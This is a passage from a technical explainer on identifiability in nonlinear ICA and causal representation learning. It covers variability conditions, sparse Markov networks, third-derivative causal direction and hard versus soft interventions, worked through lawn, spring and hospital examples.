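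The fifth step applies the assumption that the $2n$ difference vectors are linearly independent. The matrix of coefficients is therefore invertible, so every $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ is zero. Other pairs of estimates have different unknowns but the same coefficients, so the same environments work for every pair. With ten latent variables, there are 45 pairs with 20 unknowns each, and 21 environments are enough to show that all 900 unknowns are zero.

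The condition $\alpha_i = 0$ for every pair means that no two entries in row $i$ of $J_v$ can both be non-zero. Since $v$ is invertible with a smooth inverse, $J_v$ is invertible and cannot contain a row of zeros, so each row has exactly one non-zero entry. Two rows cannot have their non-zero entries in the same column, because the rows would then be proportional. Therefore, at the point where $J_v$ is evaluated, each true variable depends on exactly one estimate, and no two depend on the same one.

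### From one point to the whole space

So far the argument applies only at a single point, so $z_1$ might still depend on $\hat z_1$ at one point and on $\hat z_2$ at another. The sixth step rules this out by continuity. Along a path between the two points, the entry for $\hat z_1$ would have to fall to zero before the entry for $\hat z_2$ could become non-zero. The whole row would then be zero where the switch happens, which is impossible.

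This argument requires a continuous path between any two points in the domain of $v$. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, give a counterexample with two separate regions, where $v$ leaves the variables unchanged in one and swaps them in the other. Its Jacobian is a permutation matrix at every point, yet $\hat z_1$ corresponds to $z_1$ in one region and to $z_2$ in the other. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (2026) also notes that the two assignments don't contradict each other because no continuous path connects the regions.

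A connected region fixes the positions of the non-zero entries, but Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interaction Asymmetry* that this is not enough in general to complete the proof. The latent variable $z_2$ can have a zero derivative with respect to $\hat z_1$ everywhere and still depend on it. For example, suppose the region is U-shaped, with two arms that start at $\hat z_2 = 0$. Using two formulas from an example by Lachapelle and colleagues, we can define $z_2 = \tfrac12\bigl((\hat z_2+1)^2 + 1\bigr)$ in the left arm and the bottom, and $z_2 = e^{\hat z_2}$ in the right arm. At $\hat z_2 = 0$ both formulas have value, slope and second derivative 1, so they join smoothly. But at $\hat z_2 = 1$, $z_2$ is 2.5 in the left arm and about 2.72 in the right, so it depends on $\hat z_1$.

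*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives two conditions that together rule this out. The region must be simply connected (in one piece, with no holes that a loop could catch on), and it must stay connected when we hold any one variable fixed. The U fails the second condition because fixing $\hat z_2 = 1$ leaves two pieces. If the latent densities are positive everywhere, the region is the whole space, so both conditions hold.

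### Two variables and five environments

The smallest case uses the five Gaussian environments from the earlier table. The baseline has $\rho = (1,1)$ and $\eta = (0,0)$, and each of the other environments raises one of these four numbers by 1. Raising an $\eta_i$ changes a mean, and raising a $\rho_i$ changes a variance.

With two variables there is only one pair of estimates, so there are four unknowns. The rows of the table supply their coefficients:

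$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -z_1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -z_2 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \beta_1 \\ \beta_2 \\ \alpha_1 \\ \alpha_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is triangular with determinant 1 at every point, so we can solve for the unknowns one at a time. Raising $\eta_1$ gives $\beta_1 = 0$, and raising $\eta_2$ gives $\beta_2 = 0$. Raising $\rho_1$ gives $-z_1\beta_1 - \alpha_1 = 0$, so $\alpha_1 = 0$ because $\beta_1 = 0$. Raising $\rho_2$ gives $\alpha_2 = 0$ in the same way.

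It helps to look at these equations before differentiating them. When the mean of $z_1$ moves from 0 to 1, its log-density changes by $z_1 - \tfrac12$. The second step equates this change to a sum of one-variable functions of the estimates, so

$$z_1 = h_1(\hat z_1) + h_2(\hat z_2)$$

for some functions $h_1$ and $h_2$. When the variance halves, the log-density changes by $-\tfrac12 z_1^2$ plus a constant, so $z_1^2$ must also be a sum of one-variable functions. But squaring the sum produces the term $2h_1(\hat z_1)h_2(\hat z_2)$, which is not such a sum unless $h_1$ or $h_2$ is constant. Hence $z_1$ depends on one estimate only.

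For example, a 45-degree rotation passes both tests on the means, since $z_1 = (\hat z_1 - \hat z_2)/\sqrt2$ is a sum. It fails once a variance changes, because $z_1^2$ contains the product $\hat z_1 \hat z_2$.

If the region is the whole space, the same reasoning gives another way to carry out the sixth step for any number of variables. Every $\beta_i$ is zero, so each $z_i$ is a sum of functions that each depend on a single estimated variable. Every $\alpha_i$ is also zero, so only one function in the sum can vary.

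### What each assumption contributes

The equations come from assuming that the estimated variables are independent. Suppose we keep the five Gaussian environments but let the estimated variables depend on each other in any way. Then any smooth invertible $v$ gives a model that fits, because we can define $\hat z = v^{-1}(z)$ and give it whatever distribution results in each environment. The left side of the third step no longer has to be zero, so we get no equations, however many environments we add. Variability alone therefore doesn't rule out any $v$. It only ensures that independence gives enough different equations to solve. An environment identical to the baseline adds only the equation $0 = 0$.

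The argument assumes that both the estimated and the true latent variables are independent given $u$. Independence of the estimates makes the left side zero, and we can guarantee it by building the model that way. The right side has only $2n$ terms because the true variables are independent, which no modelling choice can guarantee. If some true variables still depend on each other given $u$, each dependent pair adds its own terms.

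The subtraction works only if the mixing function is constant. If someone moves the microphones at ten o'clock, $v$ and its Jacobian determinant change, so the determinant terms no longer cancel when we subtract an equation for a time before ten from one for a time after. The derivatives of $v$ are also no longer the same unknowns in every equation.

Invertibility lets us get from $x$ back to $z$, so that $v$ exists, and it excludes rows of zeros, which would satisfy every equation. Noise in the observations can prevent us from recovering $z$ from $x$. Li, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray, where the latent variable is the state of a lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease, and both affect the image. They first prove, under separate assumptions about the observations, that some invertible map connects the true and estimated variables,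 and then apply the derivation above.

The theory requires the *estimated* unmixing to be invertible, but Hyvärinen and colleagues hope this isn't necessary in practice. They didn't impose invertibility on the network in their simulations, and the method recovered the latent variables about as well as time-contrastive learning, the earlier method based on guessing segments.

Without enough variability, only the fifth step fails. The equations remain valid but no longer force every unknown to zero. What follows depends on which unknowns remain free, and a free unknown doesn't always mean that a false solution exists. Suppose we omit the environment that raises $\rho_2$. Then $\alpha_2$ is free, and the equations allow

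$$z_2 = h_1(\hat z_1) + h_2(\hat z_2),$$

while $z_1$ is a function of $\hat z_1$ alone (or of $\hat z_2$ alone, after relabelling). But $z_2$ has the same distribution at every value of $z_1$. If $h_1$ varied, then $h_2(\hat z_2) = z_2 - h_1(\hat z_1)$ would have a mean that moves with $\hat z_1$, and the estimates would be dependent. So $h_1$ is constant and four environments are enough here. The proof misses this because subtracting the baseline discards the baseline's own equation.

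Another partial failure occurs when a latent variable's distribution never changes, as with the humming fan at the cocktail party. Both of its unknowns drop out of the equations, which then don't restrict its row of the Jacobian. Kong and colleagues show that the other variables are still recoverable. If $n_s$ of the $n$ variables change, the proof needs $2n_s + 1$ environments and shows that each changing variable's row has exactly one non-zero entry. That entry must correspond to an estimate that also changes, because a function of an unchanging estimate would have an unchanging distribution. Under a further condition, the unchanging variables are recoverable as a group, but not one by one.

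They built an image classifier on this theory and tested it on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Its average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method. However, the theorem requires nine environments for their setting of $n_s = 4$, and the collection has only four. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that the classifier recovered the latent variables.

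### The linear mixture that remains at order one

Exponential families of order one never satisfy the Assumption of Variability, but a shorter argument still recovers a good deal. Let both models belong to such a family, with one statistic $T_i$ and one parameter $\lambda_i(u)$ for each true variable, and $\hat T_j$ and $\hat\lambda_j(u)$ for each estimate. Subtracting the baseline removes the determinant as before, and the fixed factors $Q_i$ with it:

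$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta\lambda_i(u)\, T_i(z_i) = \sum_{j=1}^n \Delta\hat\lambda_j(u)\, \hat T_j(\hat z_j) + c(u),$$

where $c(u)$ collects the terms without latent variables. This is already a linear system, in the unknowns $T_1(z_1), \dots, T_n(z_n)$. If $n$ environments besides the baseline give linearly independent changes in the parameters $\lambda_i$, we can solve it:

$$T(z) = A\,\hat T(\hat z) + d.$$

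Here $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix and $d$ is a vector, both the same at every point. The argument uses no derivatives and needs $n+1$ environments instead of $2n+1$, but it recovers the sufficient statistics $T_i(z_i)$ only up to a linear mixture. The unknowns are now the $n^2 + n$ entries of $A$ and $d$ instead of an arbitrary nonlinear function.

The harm done by the mixture depends on $T$. For Gaussians where only the means change, $T_i(z_i) = z_i$, so $z = A\hat z + d$, and the rotations that prevented identification of this family remain possible. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti note that ordinary linear ICA can remove these rotations if the latent variables are also independent in the pooled data. Suppose four equally common environments have means $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(3,3)$, with unit variances. In the pooled data, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and each has a two-humped,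 non-Gaussian distribution, so linear ICA can separate them. A 45-degree rotation moves the four means to $(0,0)$, $(2.1,-2.1)$, $(2.1,2.1)$ and $(4.2,0)$, and the rotated variables are clearly dependent. Conditional independence doesn't imply pooled independence, though. With only three of those environments, the true variables are dependent in the pooled data, so linear ICA isn't guaranteed to recover them.

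For Gaussians whose variances alone change, the mixture resolves itself. The statistic is the square, so for two variables

$$z_1^2 = a\,\hat z_1^2 + b\,\hat z_2^2 + d_1.$$

The left side is never negative, so $a$, $b$ and $d_1$ cannot be negative either. If both $a$ and $b$ were positive, the right side could be zero only at the point $\hat z = (0,0)$, if anywhere. But $z_1$ is zero along a whole line, on which $z_2$ takes every value, and the invertible map $v$ cannot map a whole line to one point. So $a$ or $b$ is zero, and $z_1$ depends on only one estimate. Khemakhem and colleagues state more generally that $A$ usually reduces to a permutation once we exclude, roughly, families in which only the mean changes. Their result doesn't require independence in the pooled data.

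Hyvärinen and colleagues present one of their simulations as a test of the general theorem, but its latent variables have order one, which is easy to overlook. Each of the five variables follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and its scale depends on $u$, the position on a two-dimensional grid. Given $u$, the log-density is $-|z_i|$ times a factor that depends on $u$, plus a constant. The only sufficient statistic is $T_i(z_i) = |z_i|$, so the Assumption of Variability cannot hold. Hyvärinen and colleagues also applied linear ICA to the network's outputs, which is the right way to separate a linear mixture of sufficient statistics. The good recovery they report therefore supports the order-one result and not the general theorem.

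## What happens when the latent variables still depend on each other?

The derivation so far assumes that the true latent variables are independent within each environment. In the lawn example, they aren't, because rain and watering affect moisture, and moisture affects growth. We can repeat the derivation without this assumption to find out what the data still determine.

### One new term for each dependent pair

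The first two steps don't use independence. Subtracting the baseline environment still removes the Jacobian determinant, so

$$\Delta \log \hat p(\hat z) = \Delta \log p(v(\hat z)),$$

where $\Delta \log p(z)$ is $\log p(z \mid u) - \log p(z \mid u_0)$. Differentiating with respect to two estimates $\hat z_k$ and $\hat z_l$ gives

$$\hat\Delta_{kl} = \sum_{i=1}^n \bigl( \Delta_{ii}\, \alpha_i + \Delta_i\, \beta_i \bigr) + \sum_{i<j} \Delta_{ij}\, \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = J_{ik} J_{jl} + J_{jk} J_{il}.$$

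As before, $J_{ik}$ is the derivative of $z_i$ with respect to $\hat z_k$. The subscripts on $\Delta$ mark derivatives: $\Delta_i$ is the change in slope from the baseline, $\Delta_{ii}$ the change in curvature, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change in the cross-derivative of $z_i$ and $z_j$. The unknowns $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the same as before, but the second sum is new. A pair of variables contributes to it only if the Markov network has an edge between them, because otherwise their cross-derivative is zero in every environment. Rainfall and growth have no edge, so they add no term. The lawn's network has four edges, so there are 12 unknowns instead of 8.

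The left side used to be zero because the estimates were independent. Now it is zero in every environment if the model has no edge between $\hat z_k$ and $\hat z_l$, or if there is an edge whose cross-derivative never changes.

### Interactions that stay constant

Suppose the latent variables depend on each other in the same way in every environment:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = m(z) + \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(z_i, u).$$

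The function $m$ can couple all the variables in any smooth way, but it doesn't depend on $u$. Subtracting the baseline therefore cancels $m$ along with the determinant, so every $\Delta_{ij}$ is zero. If the fitted model has the same form, with its own unknown $\hat m$, then the left side is zero for every pair of estimates. This leaves the equation of the independent case, and the Assumption of Variability again gives component-wise identifiability with $2n+1$ environments. The density therefore doesn't have to factorise, as long as the change in log-density between environments is a sum of one-variable functions.

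For example, join two small weights by a spring, and tie each weight to a wall by a spring of its own. Thermal motion jostles the weights, and in suitable units their displacements have the log-density

$$-\tfrac12 \kappa (z_1 - z_2)^2 - \tfrac12 a(u)\, z_1^2 - \tfrac12 b(u)\, z_2^2 + \text{const},$$

where $\kappa$ is the stiffness of the joining spring and $a$ and $b$ are those of the wall springs. If an experimenter changes only the wall springs, the cross-derivative is $\kappa$ in every environment. The correlation does change. It is 0.5 when all three springs have stiffness 1, and it falls to 0.25 when $a$ rises to 7.

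Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved a result of this kind for exponential families and named the model independently modulated component analysis. The density is

$$p(z \mid u) = \mu(z) \exp\!\left( \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_j T_{ij}(z_i)\, \lambda_{ij}(u) - \Gamma(u) \right),$$

where $\Gamma(u)$ makes it integrate to one. It differs from the 2019 family for variational autoencoders only in the factor $\mu(z)$, which no longer has to be a product of one-variable functions. The variability condition and the conclusions are the same as in 2019, so the theory separates the two weights if the stiffnesses of the wall springs change in enough different ways.

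Khemakhem and colleagues simulated five latent variables with a fixed coupling among all five and a changing precision for each. Their method, which models the density of $x$ given $u$ directly, recovered the variables better than the 2019 variational autoencoder and time-contrastive learning, especially when the mixing network had four layers instead of two. They attribute the gap to the other methods' assumption of conditional independence. This explanation is convincing for the autoencoder, which builds independence into its latent distribution, but less so for time-contrastive learning, which only learns how the segments differ. A theorem in the same paper extends time-contrastive learning to independently modulated variables, though it requires two statistics per variable and the simulated variables have one.

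Constant interactions are natural for springs but less so for causes and effects. Let $z_2 = b z_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The curvature of the log-density in $z_2$ is $-1/\sigma^2$, and the cross-derivative is $b/\sigma^2$. If the noise variance doubles in some environment, the cross-derivative stays the same only if the causal effect $b$ also doubles. Adding a constant to $z_2$ keeps the cross-derivative the same, but it changes only the first derivatives of the log-density, not the curvature.

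### Interactions that change

Zhang and colleagues treat the case in which the interactions themselves change. Their condition extends the list of slopes and curvatures by one cross-derivative for each edge of the Markov network. With $e$ edges the list has $2n + e$ entries, and at every point the differences from the baseline must include $2n + e$ linearly independent vectors. This takes at least

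$$2n + e + 1$$

environments: 13 for the lawn, and 66 for ten latent variables that all have edges to each other.

Each cross-derivative must therefore change, and not in fixed proportion to other entries. If one interaction is constant, every difference vector has a zero in the same place and the condition fails. The theorem therefore does not cover the two weights on springs. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work the case in which only some of the causal relations change.

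On the lawn, let $M = aR + bW + \text{noise}$ with noise variance $s$. The cross-derivatives are $a/s$ for rainfall and moisture, $b/s$ for watering and moisture, and $-ab/s$ for rainfall and watering. If digging in different amounts of sand changes only $a$, the first and third change in fixed proportion, so no number of such lawns satisfies the condition. If $a$, $b$ and $s$ all vary freely, none of the three cross-derivatives is determined by the other two. If the other relations and the means also vary, 13 lawns can satisfy the condition.

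If the fitted model has no edge between two estimates $\hat z_k$ and $\hat z_l$, the left side of the difference equation is zero in every environment. There are as many independent equations as unknowns, so every $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_{ij}$ is zero. Each $\gamma_{ij}$ is a sum of two products, and both products must be zero. If the first were non-zero, $z_i$ would depend on $\hat z_k$, so $\alpha_i = 0$ would mean that $z_i$ doesn't depend on $\hat z_l$. The second product would then be zero and the sum non-zero, which contradicts $\gamma_{ij} = 0$.

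This means that at every point, no true variable depends on both $\hat z_k$ and $\hat z_l$, and if two true variables have an edge between them, one cannot depend on $\hat z_k$ while the other depends on $\hat z_l$.

### Why the model must be sparse

Two estimated latent variables with an edge between them give no such restrictions on $v$. Their cross-derivative $\hat\Delta_{kl}$ is unconstrained and can differ between environments, so each new equation adds a new unknown. If the model has edges between all its variables, no pair restricts $v$, and the model can fit the data with any smooth invertible $v$.

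Zhang and colleagues therefore add a sparsity constraint. Among the models that fit perfectly, they choose one whose Markov network has the fewest edges, and they prove that this network has the same shape as the true one. Because $J_v$ is invertible, we can number the estimates so that at a given point each $z_i$ depends on $\hat z_i$. Suppose the true network has an edge between $z_1$ and $z_2$, but the estimated network has none between $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$. Then $z_1$ depends on $\hat z_1$ and $z_2$ depends on $\hat z_2$, which the second restriction forbids. The estimated network therefore contains every true edge. The true model also fits the data perfectly, so the estimated network has no more edges than the true one, and the two match.

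The constraint also keeps the non-zero entries of $J_v$ in fixed positions. When the latent variables are independent, continuity fixes these positions. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the variables are dependent, the entries can switch places from one point to another if the model is denser than necessary, but not if it is the sparsest.

Choosing the sparsest model can recover the wrong latent variables if the variability condition fails. Suppose $M = R + W + \varepsilon$ on every lawn, and only the distributions of rainfall, watering and the noise $\varepsilon$ change. Then a model with the latent variables $R$, $W$ and $M - R - W$ fits every lawn. These three are independent, so the model has no edges, and the sparsest fit replaces moisture with the part of it that rain and watering don't explain. The variability condition rules this case out, because all three cross-derivatives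 are proportional to $1/s$. More generally, if a causal model's functions stay fixed while the noise distributions change, a model with the independent noises as its latent variables always fits and has no edges. At least some of the functions have to change too to rule it out.

When the condition does hold, Zhang and colleagues prove, under a weak form of faithfulness, that if any latent variable causes another, no functions of the observations are independent in every environment. The same argument rules out models with a constant interaction. So with enough data one can in principle tell which of the two theories applies, because a model that wrongly assumes independence or a constant interaction won't fit.

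Suppose the only latent variables are moisture ($M$) and growth ($G$), and their interaction changes across environments. No model without an edge fits, and two variables can have only one edge, so every model that fits is equally sparse, including one whose latent variables are $M + G$ and $M - G$. The only pair of estimates has an edge, so it gives no equation that could exclude any of these models. Six suitable environments are enough to show that the two variables are dependent, but no number of environments would separate them. The two weights on springs can be separated because their interaction can be assumed constant.

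### Intimate neighbours

With more variables, some can be separated. Zhang and colleagues call $z_j$ an intimate neighbour of $z_i$ if, in the Markov network, $z_j$ is adjacent to $z_i$ and to every other neighbour of $z_i$. In the sparsest model, each estimate depends only on one true variable and possibly some of its intimate neighbours.

Their example has five variables. The variables $z_2$, $z_3$ and $z_4$ form a triangle, $z_1$ has an edge only to $z_2$, and $z_5$ has an edge only to $z_4$.

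| Variable | Neighbours | Intimate neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_2$ |
| $z_2$ | $z_1, z_3, z_4$ | none |
| $z_3$ | $z_2, z_4$ | $z_2, z_4$ |
| $z_4$ | $z_2, z_3, z_5$ | none |
| $z_5$ | $z_4$ | $z_4$ |

The theory recovers $z_2$ and $z_4$ individually. The estimate of $z_1$ may contain some $z_2$, the estimate of $z_5$ may contain some $z_4$, and the estimate of $z_3$ may contain some of both $z_2$ and $z_4$.

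The estimate of $z_1$ can include $z_2$, but the estimate of $z_2$ cannot include $z_1$, because that would normally add edges to the network. The log-density is a sum of three functions, one of $(z_1, z_2)$, one of $(z_2, z_3, z_4)$ and one of $(z_4, z_5)$. If we replace $z_1$ by $\hat z_1 = z_1 + z_2$, the first function becomes a function of $\hat z_1$ and $z_2$, and the network is unchanged. If we instead replace $z_2$ by $\hat z_2 = z_1 + z_2$, then $z_2 = \hat z_2 - z_1$, so the second function also involves $z_1$. This normally creates edges from $z_1$ to $z_3$ and $z_4$, which violates the sparsity constraint.

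In the lawn example, moisture has no intimate neighbours, because neither rainfall nor watering has an edge to growth. Under the theory, it can therefore be recovered on its own. The estimate of growth may also contain moisture, the estimate of rainfall may also contain watering and moisture, and the estimate of watering may also contain rainfall and moisture. A variable can be recovered on its own however many neighbours it has, as long as each neighbour lacks an edge to at least one of the others. This condition holds for five of the six variables in a denser example.

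Zhang and colleagues simulated four latent variables arranged as in the lawn example, and four in a chain where each variable causes the next. In most cases each estimate matched a single true variable, which is better separation than the theory guarantees for either graph. The model's specific assumptions about noise and mechanisms may have helped, since such assumptions can exclude mixtures that the general theorem allows. Their training also penalises arrows in the causal graph, which only approximates the theorem's constraint on edges in the Markov network.

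### Third derivatives and the direction of causation

The Markov network shows which variables interact but generally not which causes which, since a cross-derivative is the same in either order. Ignavier Ng and colleagues also recover the directions in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. They assume that each latent variable is a smooth function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the functions and noise variances can change across environments.

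Take $z_1 \to z_2$ with $z_2 = f(z_1) + \text{noise}$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The log-density contains $z_2$ only in the term $-(z_2 - f(z_1))^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z_2^2} = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial^3 \log p}{\partial z_1^2\, \partial z_2} = \frac{f''(z_1)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The curvature in the effect is constant, while the curvature in the cause varies with the effect wherever $f$ bends. Likewise, if a variable in a larger graph is a sink, meaning it has no effects of its own, every third derivative that involves it at least twice is zero.

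Differentiating the difference equation three times with respect to an estimate $\hat z_k$ that is a sink in the fitted model makes the left side zero. On the right, the change in the third derivative of each true variable $z_i$ that has effects is multiplied by $(\partial z_i / \partial \hat z_k)^3$. If the third derivatives vary enough across environments, these multipliers must all be zero, so only true sinks can depend on $\hat z_k$. A sink's neighbours in the Markov network are its direct causes, so the algorithm points all its edges towards it. The algorithm then removes the sink and repeats the procedure on the remaining variables until it has the whole causal graph.

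Ng and colleagues count at least

$$3n + 3e + t - 2s + 1$$

environments, where $t$ is the number of triangles in the Markov network and $s$ the number of sinks. The lawn has one of each, so it would need 24 environments instead of 13. The functions also cannot all be linear, because the third derivatives would then vanish everywhere. Moisture would have to respond to rain in a curve, for instance because the soil becomes saturated. On the other hand, nobody needs to know which variables changed in which environment, and several can change at once.

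The gain from third derivatives is clearest for $z_1 \to z_2 \leftarrow z_3$, the graph of rainfall, moisture and watering without growth. Its Markov network is a triangle, so with second derivatives alone, each estimate can mix all three variables. With third derivatives, $\hat z_1$ depends only on $z_1$ and $\hat z_3$ only on $z_3$, while $\hat z_2$ may still depend on all three. In general, an estimate can depend only on its own variable and that variable's surrounding parents, which are the direct causes of the variable that also directly cause all of its effects. Ng and colleagues prove the same result when the size of the noise depends on the causes, using a slightly weaker property of sinks.

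They tested the method on two three-variable graphs, a chain and a common effect of two causes. In scatter plots, the estimates of the first two variables each followed one true variable, and the estimate of the last was more mixed, consistent with the theorem. But they built the mechanisms from neural networks with an activation function made of two straight pieces. Such a network is linear between its kinks, so $f''$ and all the relevant third derivatives are zero at almost every point. The simulated data therefore don't satisfy the theorem's condition, and the good recovery must come from something else, perhaps the kinks or the fitted model's restrictions.

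### Dependence within a time step

The time-series results described earlier assume that the latent variables at time $t$ are independent given their past. This is unrealistic if the variables affect each other faster than the instruments record. For example, when someone walks, the hip and knee move together in every video frame because a bone connects them. Earlier methods for this case needed either interventions on the latent variables, which are hardly possible in the walking example, or prior knowledge of which sensors belong to which latent variable.

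Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, use the past in place of the environment. They differentiate with respect to past values, whereas Zhang and colleagues subtract a baseline. Their variability condition again has $2n + e$ entries, where $e$ counts the edges within a time step. The interaction between hip and knee must therefore depend on where the joints were a moment earlier.

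The neighbouring time steps also help to separate variables. Suppose that within one step $z_2$ has edges to $z_1$ and $z_3$, which have no edge to each other. Then $z_2$ is an intimate neighbour of both, and the theory cannot separate it from either. If the previous value of $z_1$ affects the current $z_1$ but has no edge to the current $z_2$, then $z_1$ has a neighbour that $z_2$ doesn't share, so $z_2$ is no longer an intimate neighbour of $z_1$. Similarly, $z_2$ is no longer an intimate neighbour of $z_3$ if there is a future value that only $z_3$ influences. Even two variables can become separable this way, for example if the hip affects the knee within a step and each joint otherwise depends only on its own past.

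Li and colleagues also show that the full causal graph is identifiable if any two variables with an edge between them in the same time step have different direct causes in the past. In simulations with 3 to 16 latent variables, the average correlation between estimated and true variables was between 0.91 and 0.98 on the five sparse processes and 0.79 on the one dense process, which violates the sparsity assumption. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) applies the approach to the internal representations of language models and includes a result for linear processes.

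Linear processes are a problem for the variability condition, however. Suppose

$$z_t = A z_t + B z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the matrix $A$ contains the effects within a time step and $B$ the effects of the past. Moving $A z_t$ to the left gives $(I - A) z_t = B z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The mixtures $\hat z_t = (I - A) z_t$ thus have no effects on each other within a time step, and a model with them as latent variables reproduces the data exactly. This is the same problem as on the lawns where only the noise changes. Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity*, show that the condition fails whenever there are edges within a time step and the noise is a function of the present plus a function of the past. Linear processes are a special case, so for them identifiability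 has to come from a different assumption.

Their own theorem uses an auxiliary variable $u$, such as the season or the time of day, as well as the past. The causal functions stay fixed, but the noise distribution changes with $u$. The $2n + e$ independent vectors can then come from any combination of past values and values of $u$. This can work for additive Gaussian noise, where the past alone is not enough, but it still fails for linear processes. To separate intimate neighbours, the theorem again needs a past or future variable that has an edge to one but not the other.

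In Yamada and colleagues' main simulation, with five latent variables and 256 environments, their method's estimates had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true variables, against 0.47 for the method of Li and colleagues. Recovery of the effects within a time step scored 0.95 against 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gap arises because the older method doesn't use the environment labels. With linear transitions, Yamada and colleagues' method recovered these effects less well, as their analysis predicts.

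## Why must some dependence be removed and not only changed?

Changing interactions can leave dependent variables mixed, as with moisture and growth on the lawn. A linear example shows why.

Let $z_1$ be the severity of a patient's illness and $z_2$ the dose of a drug. Doctors in hospital $u$ prescribe

$$z_2 = a_u z_1 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of severity and $a_u$ measures how strongly the hospital responds to it. We observe only $x = g(z_1, z_2)$, say a panel of blood tests. Now keep $\hat z_1 = z_1$ but replace the dose by $\hat z_2 = z_2 + c z_1$ for some number $c$. Then

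$$\hat z_2 = (a_u + c)\, z_1 + \varepsilon.$$

This model has the same form as the true one. Its mixing function subtracts $c \hat z_1$ from $\hat z_2$ and then applies $g$. Since $c$ doesn't depend on the hospital, neither does the mixing function, and the model fits every hospital exactly. If the true strengths $a_u$ are 1, 2 and 5, then $c = 3$ turns them into 4, 5 and 8. The data determine the differences between the strengths but not the strengths themselves. Adding hospitals doesn't help, because their strengths are shifted by the same $c$. Changes in the distributions of severity and noise don't help either, because the two models share these distributions.

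Soft interventions can approximate hard ones as closely as we like, but *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) proves that they can still do much worse. In the example, a hospital with $a_u = 0.01$ almost ignores severity, but a model with $c = 3$ gives the same hospital a strength of 3.01 and fits just as well. A small strength helps only if we know that it is small. If we know that $a_u$ lies between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ in one hospital, and require the same of every fitted model, then $c$ must lie between $-0.02$ and $0.02$.

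### Cutting the link

Suppose that hospital $h$ assigns doses at random, which is a hard intervention. Dose and severity are then independent there, and we can require them to be independent in every fitted model too. The covariance of $\hat z_2$ and $z_1$ in hospital $h$ is $c$ times the variance of $z_1$, so this one intervention is enough to show that $c = 0$. No number of soft interventions could show this.

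*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) shows that the argument extends to nonlinear maps for two variables and three environments. In hospital 0, doctors follow their usual dosing rule. Hospital 1 uses the same rule but has different patients, so only the distribution of severity changes. Hospital $h$ has the same mix of patients as hospital 0 but assigns doses at random.

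Subtract the log-density of hospital 0 from that of hospital 1. The dosing rule $p(z_2 \mid z_1)$ cancels along with the Jacobian determinant, which leaves

$$\Delta \hat q_1(\hat z_1) = \Delta q_1(z_1).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\hat z_2$ gives $0 = \Delta q_1'(z_1)\, \partial z_1 / \partial \hat z_2$. If the slope $\Delta q_1'$ is never zero, for example when severity is Gaussian and its mean shifts, then $z_1$ depends only on $\hat z_1$.

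In hospital $h$, the joint density is a product of one factor for severity and one for dose. The severity factors of the two models match, so what remains is

$$\hat p_h(\hat z_2) = p_h\bigl(v_2(\hat z_1, \hat z_2)\bigr) \left| \frac{\partial v_2}{\partial \hat z_2} \right|.$$

For each fixed $\hat z_1$, the equation means that $v_2$, as a function of $\hat z_2$, carries the density $\hat p_h$ to the density $p_h$. Only two monotonic functions can do this. The increasing one sends each percentile of the first distribution to the same percentile of the second, and the decreasing one sends the 30th percentile to the 70th and so on. Since $v$ is smooth and invertible, $v_2$ cannot switch between the two as $\hat z_1$ varies, so $z_2$ depends on $\hat z_2$ alone.

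This last step fails with a soft intervention because the density of the dose still varies with severity, so the function that maps one density to the other can vary with severity too. The map $z_2 = \hat z_2 - c \hat z_1$ from the linear example is one such function.

### Which environment has no link?

The proof assumes that the true and the fitted model remove the link in the same environment. Suppose the link strengths in three hospitals are 0, 1 and 2, and we know only that *some* hospital assigns doses at random. With $c = -1$ the strengths become $-1$, 0 and 1, so the false model also has one hospital without a link, the second instead of the first. Its latent variable $z_2 - z_1$ measures how far a dose departs from the second hospital's usual practice. These departures are pure noise in the second hospital, so they look like randomised doses. With $c = -2$ the third hospital appears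 to randomise.

Requiring the link to vanish in at least one hospital therefore narrows an infinite family of models to three, and to choose among them we must know which hospital randomises. When several hospitals have the same strength, we can sometimes choose without knowing this. If the strengths are 0, 0, 1 and 2, only the true model has two hospitals without a link, so we can pick the model in which the link vanishes most often. If they are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, this rule picks the wrong model, because that model has three hospitals without a link and the true one has two.

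Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting how environments may differ. In their two-variable theorem, one environment is known to have no interventions, and each of the other two has a hard intervention on a different variable. Which environment targets which variable can be unknown. The link strengths in the three environments are then $a$, $a$ and 0. Setting $c = -a$ would change them to 0, 0 and $-a$. This is ruled out because an intervention would then create a link, and hard interventions can only remove links.

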